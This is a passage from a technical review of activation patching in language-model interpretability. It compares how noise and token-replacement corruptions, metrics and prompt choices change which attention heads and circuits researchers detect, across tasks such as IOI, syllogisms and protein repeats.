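score = ½ × [ (P patched(r) − P corrupted(r)) / P corrupted(r) + (P corrupted(r') − P patched(r')) / P patched(r') ]

The first term is the rise in the probability of the right answer, divided by that probability in the corrupted run. If a patch adds 0.01, the term is 0.1 when the corrupted value is 0.1, but 10 when it is 0.001. Token replacement usually made the corrupted value tiny, and this measure gave an extremely sharp peak. Zhang and Nanda attribute the sharpness to the small denominator, which magnifies the differences between layers. Noise usually left a larger probability, so the magnification was much weaker.

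Normalizing the logit difference carries its own risk because the denominator, the clean logit difference minus the corrupted one, can change sign. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports this problem in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The gap was negative with corruptions that produced realistic jets. Gaussian noise at every strength tested, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations, pushed the model so strongly toward one class that the gap would have become positive. If a patch raises the logit difference by 1, its normalized score is −0.5 with a gap of −2 and 0.25 with a gap of 4. The same effect on the logits would therefore make the component look harmful under one corruption and helpful under the other. Reporting the raw logit differences of both runs makes such a reversal visible.

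### Patching several layers together

The two-to-fivefold difference in factual recall also depends on restoring adjacent MLP layers as a group, a technique called sliding window patching. Li and Janson explain that Meng and colleagues used it because the effects of single layers under noise are very small. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, neither corruption gave a strong peak in the middle layers with any metric.

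They measured what grouping adds by comparing it with the sum of the individual effects. For a window of five centered on layer 4, for example, they restored layers 2 to 6 together, then restored each of them separately and added up the five scores. Under noise, with probability as the metric, the joint peak exceeded the summed peak by these factors:

| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
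|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Across the other combinations of corruption, metric and window size, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. Smoothing can't explain this, because both calculations combine the same layers.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. First, restoring only one layer leaves its neighbors computing from partly corrupted inputs and adding the results to the residual stream. Restoring the whole group stops corrupted information from passing through those layers. Second, the layers may together carry out a step that none of them can do alone, as with the inputs to an AND gate.

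When effects are measured in probability, the joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects without any interaction between the layers. Suppose the right answer starts at 10% and each of five layers would add 0.4 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 4.2 percentage points, so the five separate effects sum to 21. Restoring all five together adds 2 to the logit and raises the probability to 45%, a gain of 35 points. The joint effect is 1.7 times the sum, close to the measured 1.75, because softmax is not linear. But the excess also appeared in measures other than probability, so softmax can't be the whole explanation.

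A peak at layer 16 in a plot with windows of five layers is a joint effect of layers 14 to 18. It doesn't show that layer 16 matters much by itself, or more than the other four. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. Changing the corruption can sometimes make single layers informative. Li and Janson used their learned constant and found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability on their own.

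### Lists of heads are not rankings

Zhang and Nanda's lists show which heads passed a threshold, but not how much the ranking of all the heads changed. Two lists can contain the same heads even if the scores rank those heads in opposite orders, and a small change in score can move a head across the threshold.

The threshold changes with the corruption. Suppose the mean effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.04 and a head scoring 0.05 passes. If another corruption increases the effects of a few other heads and the standard deviation rises to 0.03, the threshold becomes 0.06. The first head then no longer passes, even though its score hasn't changed.

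A rank correlation over all the components would avoid this problem. Li and Janson compared replacement values on IOI and found that a learned constant came closest to patching from prompts with random names, with a correlation of 0.907. They didn't include noise, so their comparison gives no correlation between noise and token replacement.

Lu and colleagues give limited evidence of how much a ranking varies when the corruption stays the same. Using only noise on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, they chose layer 19 because its MLP block had the largest effect on 128 facts. On another 128 facts, layer 21 had a slightly larger effect, raising the logit difference by 0.496, compared with 0.457 for layer 19. If two components this close swapped ranks between noise and token replacement, the choice of prompts could easily be the cause, so the swap would be weak evidence that the type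 of corruption matters.

### Newer models

The largest model Zhang and Nanda tested has 6 billion parameters, and few researchers seem to have repeated the comparison on newer language models. Lu and colleagues studied Mixtral and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, but they did not test token replacement on either.

Kulumba and colleagues made the closest later comparison. They replaced the French-switching trigger in Gaperon-8B with either noise or common English words, using five random draws per prompt. Under noise, the MLP in the last layer, layer 31, had the largest effect of any component, restoring about 62% of the gap in their main experiment. In the paired comparison, its scores under the two corruptions differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. It also tended to score high with common words on the same prompts where it scored high under noise.

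Noising gave less uniform results. Kulumba and colleagues inserted the last token's residual-stream state from the corrupted run into the clean run. When the corruption used common words, this removed around 95% of the preference for French. When it used noise, the insertion removed more than 100% at every layer, so the model ended up with less preference for French than in the fully corrupted run.

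The corrupted runs had different starting points too. The median logit difference between French and English words was about 5.5 with the trigger intact, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words. Noise therefore lowered the median by about 6.4 and common words lowered it by 7.9, so a patch with the same effect on the logits would score almost a quarter higher under noise. The noise results also varied more from prompt to prompt, and in at least one case noise did not make the model favor English.

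This comparison covers one MLP and the residual stream at a few layers. Kulumba and colleagues scored individual heads only under noise and only in layers 3 to 6, where no head accounted for more than about 3% of the gap. Because these effects are so small and evenly spread, the ranking of heads could change considerably between corruptions even if the overall description of the circuit stayed the same.

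## How do the rankings change when different tokens are replaced?

On the IOI task, the list of detected heads depends more on which names the researcher corrupts than on whether the corruption uses noise or replacement. Zhang and Nanda compared two replacements in GPT-2 small, each on 500 prompts, with the same denoising procedure and detection threshold as before. For example, a clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose correct completion is "Mary".

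- Replacing S2 with the indirect object, as before, makes "John" the right answer.
- Replacing S1 and IO with unrelated names gives "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer.

The table lists the heads they detected using the logit difference.

| Class | S2 replaced by IO | S1 and IO replaced by unrelated names |
|---|---|---|
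| Induction Heads | 5.5 | None |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The two lists share only three of nine heads, whereas noise and replacement shared seven of eight when both corrupted S2 and all five when both corrupted S1 and IO. Different lists don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that varying the frequency of input tokens produced circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable.

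Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn to make the search more complete. Together, the two replacements find all three main Name Mover Heads, but only 9 of the circuit's 26 heads in total. They miss S-Inhibition Head 7.3, Induction Head 6.9 and both main Duplicate Token Heads.

The output metric also affects which heads are detected. With unrelated names at S1 and IO, KL divergence detected the three Name Mover Heads but neither negative head. Probability detected only head 9.9, and it could hardly have detected a negative head, because the probability of "Mary" was already close to zero.

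### Why do the S-Inhibition Heads disappear?

Zhang and Nanda suggest that patching traces different information depending on which tokens are replaced. Replacing S2 changes which name is the indirect object and its position. Replacing S1 and IO changes the names themselves but not their positions, so patching highlights the heads that process those names.

This explains why the Name Mover Heads appear but doesn't fully explain why the S-Inhibition Heads disappear. The second replacement also removes the repeated name, so the S-Inhibition Heads should produce different outputs in the two runs.

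This is probably because "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, though Zhang and Nanda did not test this directly. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head's clean output steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John", or from the position where "John" first appeared. They may then copy "Bob" but can't copy "Mary". Restoring a Name Mover Head does help, because its stored output already contains "Mary".

A toy model with one steering head, S, and one copying head, N, illustrates the reasoning. N adds a total of 4 to the logits of the names it copies, and S steers it away from the repeated name. If no name is repeated, N splits this total equally between the first two names. Scores are shares of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

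| Names in the corrupted prompt | Denoising S | Denoising N | Noising S | Noising N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, Bob … John | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| John, Mary … Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, S scores zero under denoising even though its output differs between the runs. The answer requires both the steering signal and a "Mary" to copy (an AND arrangement), and restoring S brings back only the signal. The third row also has no repeated name, but it contains both "John" and "Mary", so restoring S is enough.

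Zhang and Nanda's experiments with noise fit this explanation. Adding noise to S2 hides the repetition but leaves the first two names readable, as in the third row. With this noise, they detected S-Inhibition Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they added noise to S1 and IO instead, they detected none. The evidence is indirect, since noise may also disturb the model in other ways.

The toy model doesn't explain why replacing S2 missed Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 10.0. After that replacement, a Name Mover Head copies "John" instead of "Mary", so restoring the head should change the logit difference about twice as much as when it copies an unrelated name. But the gap between the clean and corrupted runs should also be about twice as large, so the normalized score would stay roughly the same.

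The detection threshold may explain the difference, since the large effects of the S-Inhibition Heads and head 5.5 raise the threshold when S2 changes. If so, heads 9.6 and 10.0 have similar effects under both corruptions.

### What should noising show?

If the explanation is correct, noising should reveal both the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, even with unrelated names. Noising starts from the clean prompt, where "Mary" is available to copy. If an S-Inhibition Head's output is replaced with its output from the "Alice and Bob" prompt, the head would no longer steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so the preference for "Mary" should weaken.

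Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising. The closest noising test is by Wang and colleagues, who replaced the activations of heads with activations from prompts containing three unrelated names. They used path patching, which changes what a component passes to selected later components without changing its other effects.

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. They then patched only what each head passes to the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which determine where those heads attend. Patching four heads this way lowered the logit difference, and they named these four S-Inhibition Heads.

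Both groups appeared, as predicted. But the test isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues also replaced S2, and they found the S-Inhibition Heads by looking specifically for heads that influence the Name Mover Heads. Noising each head's whole output with the "Alice and Bob … John" prompt would be a more direct test.

The toy model also fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that noising and denoising agree less when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. It can't explain all of the disagreement, some of which probably comes from backup heads.

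### Eight ways to change the names

Heimersheim and Nanda list corruptions of a similar prompt, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table groups their examples by what happens to the indirect object and whether a name still occurs twice.

| Corrupted names | Answer | Indirect object's name | Indirect object's position | Repeated name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Alice … John | Alice | Changed | Same | Yes |
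| Alice, Mary … Alice | Mary | Same | Same | Yes |
| Alice, Bob … Alice | Bob | Changed | Same | Yes |
| John, Mary … Mary | John | Changed | Changed | Yes |
| Mary, John … Mary | John | Changed | Same | Yes |
| John, Mary … Alice | None | No clear indirect object | No clear indirect object | No |
| Alice, Mary … John | None | No clear indirect object | No clear indirect object | No |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | None | No clear indirect object | No clear indirect object | No |

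The first three prompts change the names but keep the grammatical pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda use them to find where the model represents the names' values. The correct answer to the second prompt is still "Mary", so it provides no different answer r' for the logit difference.

The fourth and fifth prompts both make "John" the answer, but only the fourth moves the indirect object to the first position. Comparing them can separate the effect of a name's value from the effect of its position. If a head records only where the repeated name first occurred, its output should change with the fourth prompt and stay the same with the fifth.

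Heimersheim and Nanda describe the fifth corruption as changing the names' positions without changing which one is the subject. Taken literally, that would produce "Mary, John … John", which moves "Mary" but keeps it as the answer. The logit difference would then hardly change between the runs, and dividing by that small change would make the normalized scores unstable. Their example instead keeps the position fixed and changes the name, which matches what they say the corruption traces.

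The sixth and seventh prompts test whether a component depends on a name occurring twice. The last prompt changes every name, and Heimersheim and Nanda use it to find and confirm all the relevant components. However, the toy model suggests that denoising with entirely new names may miss heads that only steer attention between the original names.

Zhang and Nanda's second replacement, "Alice, Bob … John", is not on the list. It changes the values of two names and removes the repetition, so its scores reflect both changes. "Alice, Bob … Alice" would come closer to isolating the names' values, since it keeps the repetition and the positions.

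Some corruptions also guarantee that patching will miss part of the circuit. The fourth and sixth prompts differ from the clean one only at S2, so patching at any earlier position gives a score of zero. This includes the token after S1, where Previous Token Heads store information that the Induction Heads later use.

Corrupting one word at a time can also show which words a component depends on. For their imagined "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing either "Nobel" or "Peace" with a random word. If the attention head just copies "Nobel", noising it should affect the output only when "Nobel" is replaced. Noising the neuron that responds to the two words together should affect the output in both cases.

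### Repetition and letter identity in syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used two replacements on a task with a similar structure. They gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the correct completion is "C". B is the middle term, which links the two premises. They used denoising and measured the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B".

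For the first corruption, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". This breaks the link and makes "B" the right answer. Patching attention heads pointed to heads 11.10 and 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium. (Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small is unrelated.) In the second premise, head 11.10 carries information from the second B to the position of C and lowers the logit of the letter it attends to. They conclude that this head suppresses the repeated middle term.

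For the second corruption, they replaced every letter but still measured the logits of the original "C" and "B", to find where the model stores the letters and how they reach the final position. Restoring the residual stream had the largest positive effect at the position of "C" and the most negative effects at the two positions of "B". This is expected if each position stores its own letter, because restoring a position brings its letter back into a prompt that no longer contains it.

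As in IOI, breaking the repetition reveals how the model uses the repetition, while replacing all the values reveals where it stores them.

### Information from worked examples

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) corrupted worked examples in a prompt to find out how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from them. One prompt pairs Moldova with Chisinau, Georgia with Tbilisi and Tanzania with Dodoma, then gives Germany and leaves the model to supply the capital.

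They patched connections between token positions rather than individual heads. For each connection, they replaced the information that one position provides to another through attention with the information from a corrupted prompt, which is a form of noising. They did this in every head and layer at once and measured how far accuracy fell. They tested five tasks, and for each one they patched within a reduced circuit that kept at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on prompts with ten examples.

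The corruptions differed in how much they preserved. Some used other correct pairs, such as Montenegro with Podgorica. Others kept the type of word but broke the pairing, for example by putting Zagreb after Georgia. The most destructive used random words. The table shows which corruptions reduced accuracy on the capitals task.

| Connection | Other correct pairs | Same type, wrong pairing | Random words |
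|---|---|---|---|
| From each example's capital to the final position | No | Yes | Yes |
| From one example's capital to the next | No | No | Yes |
| From one country to the next | No | No | Yes |

Bakalova and colleagues don't report an overlap score, but the table shows that random words identify all three connections, wrong pairings identify one of them, and other correct pairs identify none. Each list therefore contains the next, whereas in IOI each replacement found heads that the other missed. One reason may be that random words remove both the type and the pairing, while a wrong pairing removes only the pairing.

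The connections between countries show this most clearly. With three examples, the circuit's accuracy was 79%. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the earlier countries with either random words or other countries, then patched the resulting information from the final country (Germany, in the prompt above) into the final position. Accuracy fell to 58% with random words, but was 80% with other countries. The model therefore seems to use the fact that the earlier words are countries, but not which countries they are.

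The type of corruption also affected the kind of mistake the model made. After the researchers patched the connections from the examples' answers to the final position, wrong pairings often led the model to give another capital, while random words often led it to copy the country or another word from the prompt. The foil therefore differs, so wrong pairings are suited to studying why the model gave the right capital rather than another, and random words to studying why it gave a capital at all.

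The same corruption can give different results on another task. When the examples paired athletes with sports, using the wrong sport for each athlete left accuracy above 90% of the full level. The model apparently needed only examples that contained athletes and sports, whether or not the pairings were correct. A researcher who used only wrong pairings would conclude that the connections to the final position matter for capitals but hardly matter for sports, even though using random words would show that they matter for both.

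### Four corruptions of a deduction

Changing different parts of a logical argument can identify overlapping groups of heads. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that work through lists of facts and rules, such as "A is true" and "If A then F". The prompts included solved problems, and the models wrote out each step. Nguyen and colleagues used denoising to measure how much each head raised the probability of the right token at a particular decision.

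| What the corruption changes | Decision measured |
|---|---|
| A fact used in the argument | Which fact to use next |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether the step needs another fact |
| The condition of one rule | Which rule to apply |
| The order of search in the solved problems | Which fact to use next |

Each corruption produced two lists of heads. Patching the altered tokens identified heads that read the relevant information, and patching the token just before the decision identified heads that use it.

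In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 were among the top five reading heads whether the corruption replaced facts, rule conditions or whole rules. The deciding heads were more specialized, though 17.24 contributed to several decisions. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the heads shared across corruptions were mainly deciding heads. Nguyen and colleagues did not calculate the overlap between complete rankings.

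The first three corruptions also involve different decisions, so the altered tokens alone don't explain the differences between their lists. The first and fourth allow a better comparison, because both measure which fact the model uses next. Across the models tested, the heads that followed the search order tended to be in earlier layers than the heads that selected a fact. The layers identified for the same decision therefore depended on whether the researchers corrupted a fact or the solved problems.

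### When the corrupted token makes little difference

Sometimes none of the token replacements tested identifies a specialized group of heads. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* corrupted "The number of a's in apple is" in three ways, by changing the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. In Qwen2.5-3B, none of the three revealed attention heads that specialize in carrying information about letters. Restoring whole attention layers had mild effects, under 5%, scattered across the model. One late head, 32.4, consistently had a negative score of about 10–15%.

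This result may be due more to the model than to the corruptions. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to most of these prompts whatever the correct count, so it may have no dedicated counting heads that any corruption could reveal.

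## If two corruptions give different circuits, does the model use different mechanisms?

The model uses the same mechanism if the clean prompt stays the same. The clean run is identical whichever corrupted prompt a researcher compares it with, so changing the corruption changes only which parts of the computation get credit. If the clean prompts also differ, for instance because the researcher reworded them, the model may use different mechanisms.

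With the clean prompts fixed, two corruptions can rank the components differently for three reasons:

- The corruptions remove different information, so the researcher is asking a different question with each. The two name replacements in IOI are probably an example.
- Both corruptions remove the same information, but one gives a cleaner ranking, with fewer unimportant components near the top.
- The scores vary by chance, because the researcher measured them on a limited sample of prompt pairs.

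### Overlap, recall and faithfulness

To compare two rankings, researchers usually keep the highest-scoring components of each and treat them as circuits. The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Recall is the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. Suppose one corruption gives a circuit of 100 components, another gives 200, and they share 90. The larger circuit contains 90% of the smaller one, but the Jaccard index is only 90/210, or 0.43, which makes the circuits look quite different.

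Neither measure shows whether the circuits do the same job. To test that, a researcher can find a circuit C with one corrupted prompt, x', and then measure its faithfulness with another, x'':

faithfulness of C under x'' = [Y(C clean, all others from x'') − Y(x'')] / [Y(x) − Y(x'')]

A value near 1 means that C preserves the answer even when every other component's activation comes from the new corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda's two lists of IOI heads come from single patches, so we can see how much the two lists overlap but not whether either would pass this test.

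| Explanation | Overlap, compared with repeated samples using one corruption | Recall | Faithfulness under the other corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Lower | Each circuit misses part of the other | Low in at least one direction |
| One mechanism, ranked more or less cleanly | Lower | The larger circuit contains most of the smaller one | High in both directions |
| Chance | About the same | No consistent pattern | About as high as under the original corruption |

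Chance can change a circuit a lot without changing its function. If either of two heads can supply a signal, as in an OR gate, a search for a small circuit has to keep only one of them, and a slight change in the prompts can determine which.

Low faithfulness doesn't prove that there are two mechanisms. A circuit found by swapping landmarks leaves out components that respond the same way to any landmark, so it may fail a test with noise even though those components are part of the same mechanism.

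### Four corruptions of a repeated protein segment

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in ESM-3, a protein language model. Such models are transformers that fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, either exactly or with some substitutions. When Pomerants and colleagues hid one amino acid in one copy, ESM-3 could usually recover it from the other. Its accuracy was 99.8% on synthetic repeats, 99.0% on exact natural repeats and 79.0% on approximate ones.

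To find the components responsible, they corrupted the copy that had no missing amino acid. They used four strategies:

| Strategy | What replaces the amino acids | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Similar residues | The substitutes that score highest in BLOSUM62, a table based on evolutionary patterns | Biochemical similarity |
| Dissimilar residues | The substitutes that score lowest in the same table | The length of the segment |
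| Permutation | The same amino acids in random order | The composition of the segment |
| Masking | Mask tokens, which mark a position as unknown | The length of the segment |

They applied the two substitution strategies and masking to 20%, 50% or 100% of the segment, which gave ten corruptions including permutation.

Any damage to a protein could hurt the model's predictions, even damage outside the repeat. To check for this, Pomerants and colleagues applied the same corruption to a control segment of equal size, which was just as far from the copy with the missing amino acid but on its other side. All the corruptions did much more harm to the predictions when applied to the repeat than to the control segment. Corrupting only 20% of the repeat had the weakest effect, while replacing 50% with dissimilar residues was nearly as harmful as full corruption. The effects were smaller in natural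 proteins than in synthetic ones, probably because natural proteins contain other clues to the missing amino acid.

Circuit discovery used four corruptions: similar residues at 100%, masking at 100%, dissimilar residues at 50%, and permutation. For each corruption, the heads and MLPs were scored on 500 pairs of sequences, using integrated gradients and the log-probability of the right amino acid. The next step was to look for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

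Corrupting prompts with similar residues gave the smallest circuits, although dissimilar residues came close on synthetic and exact repeats. The circuits from the other corruptions contained most of the components in the smallest circuit, especially for approximate repeats. Each circuit was also about as faithful under another corruption as the circuit found with that corruption. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that all four corruptions reveal a shared core mechanism, and that similar residues rank its components best.

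The evidence for this conclusion is the faithfulness test, in which the small circuit still worked when the components outside it took their values from a masked segment. Similar residues are a mild corruption, so the circuit might have been small only because those components kept nearly normal activations, which could have left a second mechanism intact. If masking had disrupted such a mechanism, the small circuit should have failed.

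However, all four corruptions damage the same information, the copy that supplies the answer. Their agreement doesn't imply that corruptions that damage different information would also agree.

The same tests did find a difference between tasks. The circuit for approximate repeats included about 17% of ESM-3's components and also worked on exact repeats. The circuits for synthetic and exact repeats included about 14% and did not fully work on approximate repeats. The model therefore seems to need extra components when the copies differ.

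Pomerants and colleagues also checked individual neurons, because some responded to groups of similar amino acids defined by BLOSUM62, and using BLOSUM62 to corrupt the sequences might have favored those neurons. When they used permutation instead, they recovered 83% of all the neurons and 73.5% of those they had matched to BLOSUM62 groups or other biological categories. The corruption may have had some influence, since the second figure is lower, but most of the biological neurons don't depend on it.

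Permutation may also have missed some of the neurons by chance. Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search on five samples of sequences, using the similar-residue corruption each time. Of the 180 heads that appeared in any of the five circuits, 149 appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any circuit, only 3,394 appeared in at least four.

### Different words, interchangeable circuits

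Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the type of corruption fixed and changed the words in the clean prompts. In their main task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to repeat the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second occurrence of the five words with other random words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a condition that mixed the bands. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

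The study used ACDC, which tests the connections between components one at a time and removes those that can be corrupted with little change to the output. Overlap here therefore refers to connections. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. The lower figure is weak evidence that large models process rare and common words differently, because circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 more. Most of the variation in structure was due to chance, and the choice of band had a small additional effect.

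The test of whether this effect reflected different computations started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

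They also ran a test that doesn't depend on finding a circuit. They copied the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones.

However, the circuits did not work equally well on all bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two bands of more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The result is compatible with a single mechanism, but it means a circuit found on easy prompts can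 leave out connections that harder prompts need.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control to check whether their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines which rule applies. Under one rule the model must copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and disabling the MLPs did the opposite, so the two rules relied on different components.

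The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average across samples, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not improve accuracy on the other.

The two mechanisms in this control are sharply separated by design, so the tests might miss two similar mechanisms in an ordinary language model. The circuits also don't specify token positions, so the transfer test wouldn't detect it if two bands used the same connection at different positions. Transfer was 94–99% on a second task, subject-verb agreement, but Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated only the main tests on it. All the pretrained models belong to one family.

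They also found that a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look faithful. Keeping every connection that leaves a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raises the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Pomerants and colleagues used the lenient version, testing whole components, so their results show that the four corruptions identify interchangeable sets of components, but not that those components exchange the same information.

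### Do rephrased prompts use different circuits?

Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about rephrased prompts. They extracted a separate circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, scoring connections by conductance. In this task, the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. The circuits formed two groups according to the prompts' templates (sentence patterns), with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found that circuits varied with the template in Pythia-160M and in other tasks. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible.

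Low overlap between two circuits doesn't by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms, because the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared could replace one another despite low overlap. Near-zero overlap is stronger evidence, since it is below even the 0.211 overlap for the two rules in their control. The missing test is to run the circuits from one group on prompts from the other. Wu and colleagues describe one related case. They patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favored a singular verb. The circuit failed to transfer, but a single case can't show how common such failures are.

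The templates also differ in which word the researchers corrupted, as these two examples show:

| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Corrupted word |
|---|---|---|
| "The driver from the cities" | "The drivers from the cities" | First noun |
| "The drivers that the teacher" | "The drivers that the teachers" | Last noun |

In the first pair, attention heads have to carry information about "driver" to the end of the prompt. In the second, the relevant noun is already the last word, so no head needs to carry its number, and every component at earlier positions scores zero. If the two groups of circuits divide this way, their low overlap may depend more on the subject's position than on the wording. A fairer comparison would corrupt the same noun in both templates, such as "The driver from the cities" and "The driver next to the cities".

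Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this problem with a method that needs no corrupted prompt. It uses a single run of the model to trace the signals that make each head attend where it does. On IOI, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the subject. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording instead. The template therefore affects the circuit even when no corruption is used. But Franco and colleagues also grouped the circuits by overlap and did not test whether one could replace another.

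Franco and colleagues also found that shared components can be misleading. Head 9.9, a Name Mover Head, appears in the circuits for both name orders, so a comparison of component lists would count it as agreement. But the signals that direct its attention are very different in the two cases. When the indirect object comes second, four other heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model relies on more general cues from the structure of the sentence. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers call them suggestive but not conclusive.

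### How much do circuits change by chance?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results depend on the sample of prompts. They calculated the exact noising effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for individual prompt pairs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across pairs was often about half its mean. With 100 pairs, the average would have a standard error of about 5% of the mean, so two connections whose true effects differ by 5% could easily swap ranks. The gradient estimates varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

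They then used a gradient method to extract circuits repeatedly from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

| Change in the data | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
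| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. But the circuits from resampled prompts were much less accurate, so the rows may not be directly comparable. Some circuits were also tiny. In a related experiment, circuits for IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama had only 3 to 12 connections. If two circuits have six connections each and differ in one, their overlap is only 5/7, or 0.71.

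Stability also depended on the model and the task. With resampled prompts, the average overlap on IOI was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama 3.2 1B, whereas subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. By that standard, the IOI circuits in both models are unstable.

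Méloux and colleagues' figure of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts and the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between templates can both be correct. Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues first averaged the scores over a whole dataset, which hides differences between individual prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the amount of noise added to the embeddings in GPT-2 small, and the circuits changed with it. They interpret this as a change in the question being asked, since low noise tests which components respond to small disturbances and high noise tests which respond to large ones. They did not test whether a circuit found with one amount of noise stays faithful under another, so some of the change could also come from differences in how reliably each amount of noise ranks the components of the same mechanism.

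### Circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap

High overlap between the circuits from two corruptions is weak evidence of a common mechanism if circuits for unrelated tasks overlap as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent (different examples of a task use the same components) and whether they are specific to one task. They used six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

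Each task's circuit consisted of the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. When the components were heads and whole MLP layers, the circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the components selected for each example, so the circuits were consistent. But they were not specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Circuits made of neurons were inconsistent but specific. Their median coverage was only 3.9%, but disabling a task's own neurons did far more damage than disabling those of other tasks.

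Circuits of heads and MLP layers for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, mainly because they shared many MLP layers. For the same task, circuits from two different scoring methods had an overlap of only 0.23. The scoring method therefore affected the circuits more than the task did, so a researcher comparing corruptions has to keep the method fixed.

The protein circuits may have the same problem, since they included most of ESM-3's MLP layers. But they contained only about 158 of its 1,152 attention heads, so the MLP layers can't explain all of their agreement. Testing a circuit from an unrelated task under each corruption would be a useful control. If that circuit preserved the answer equally well, faithfulness across corruptions would not be evidence of a shared mechanism for repeats.

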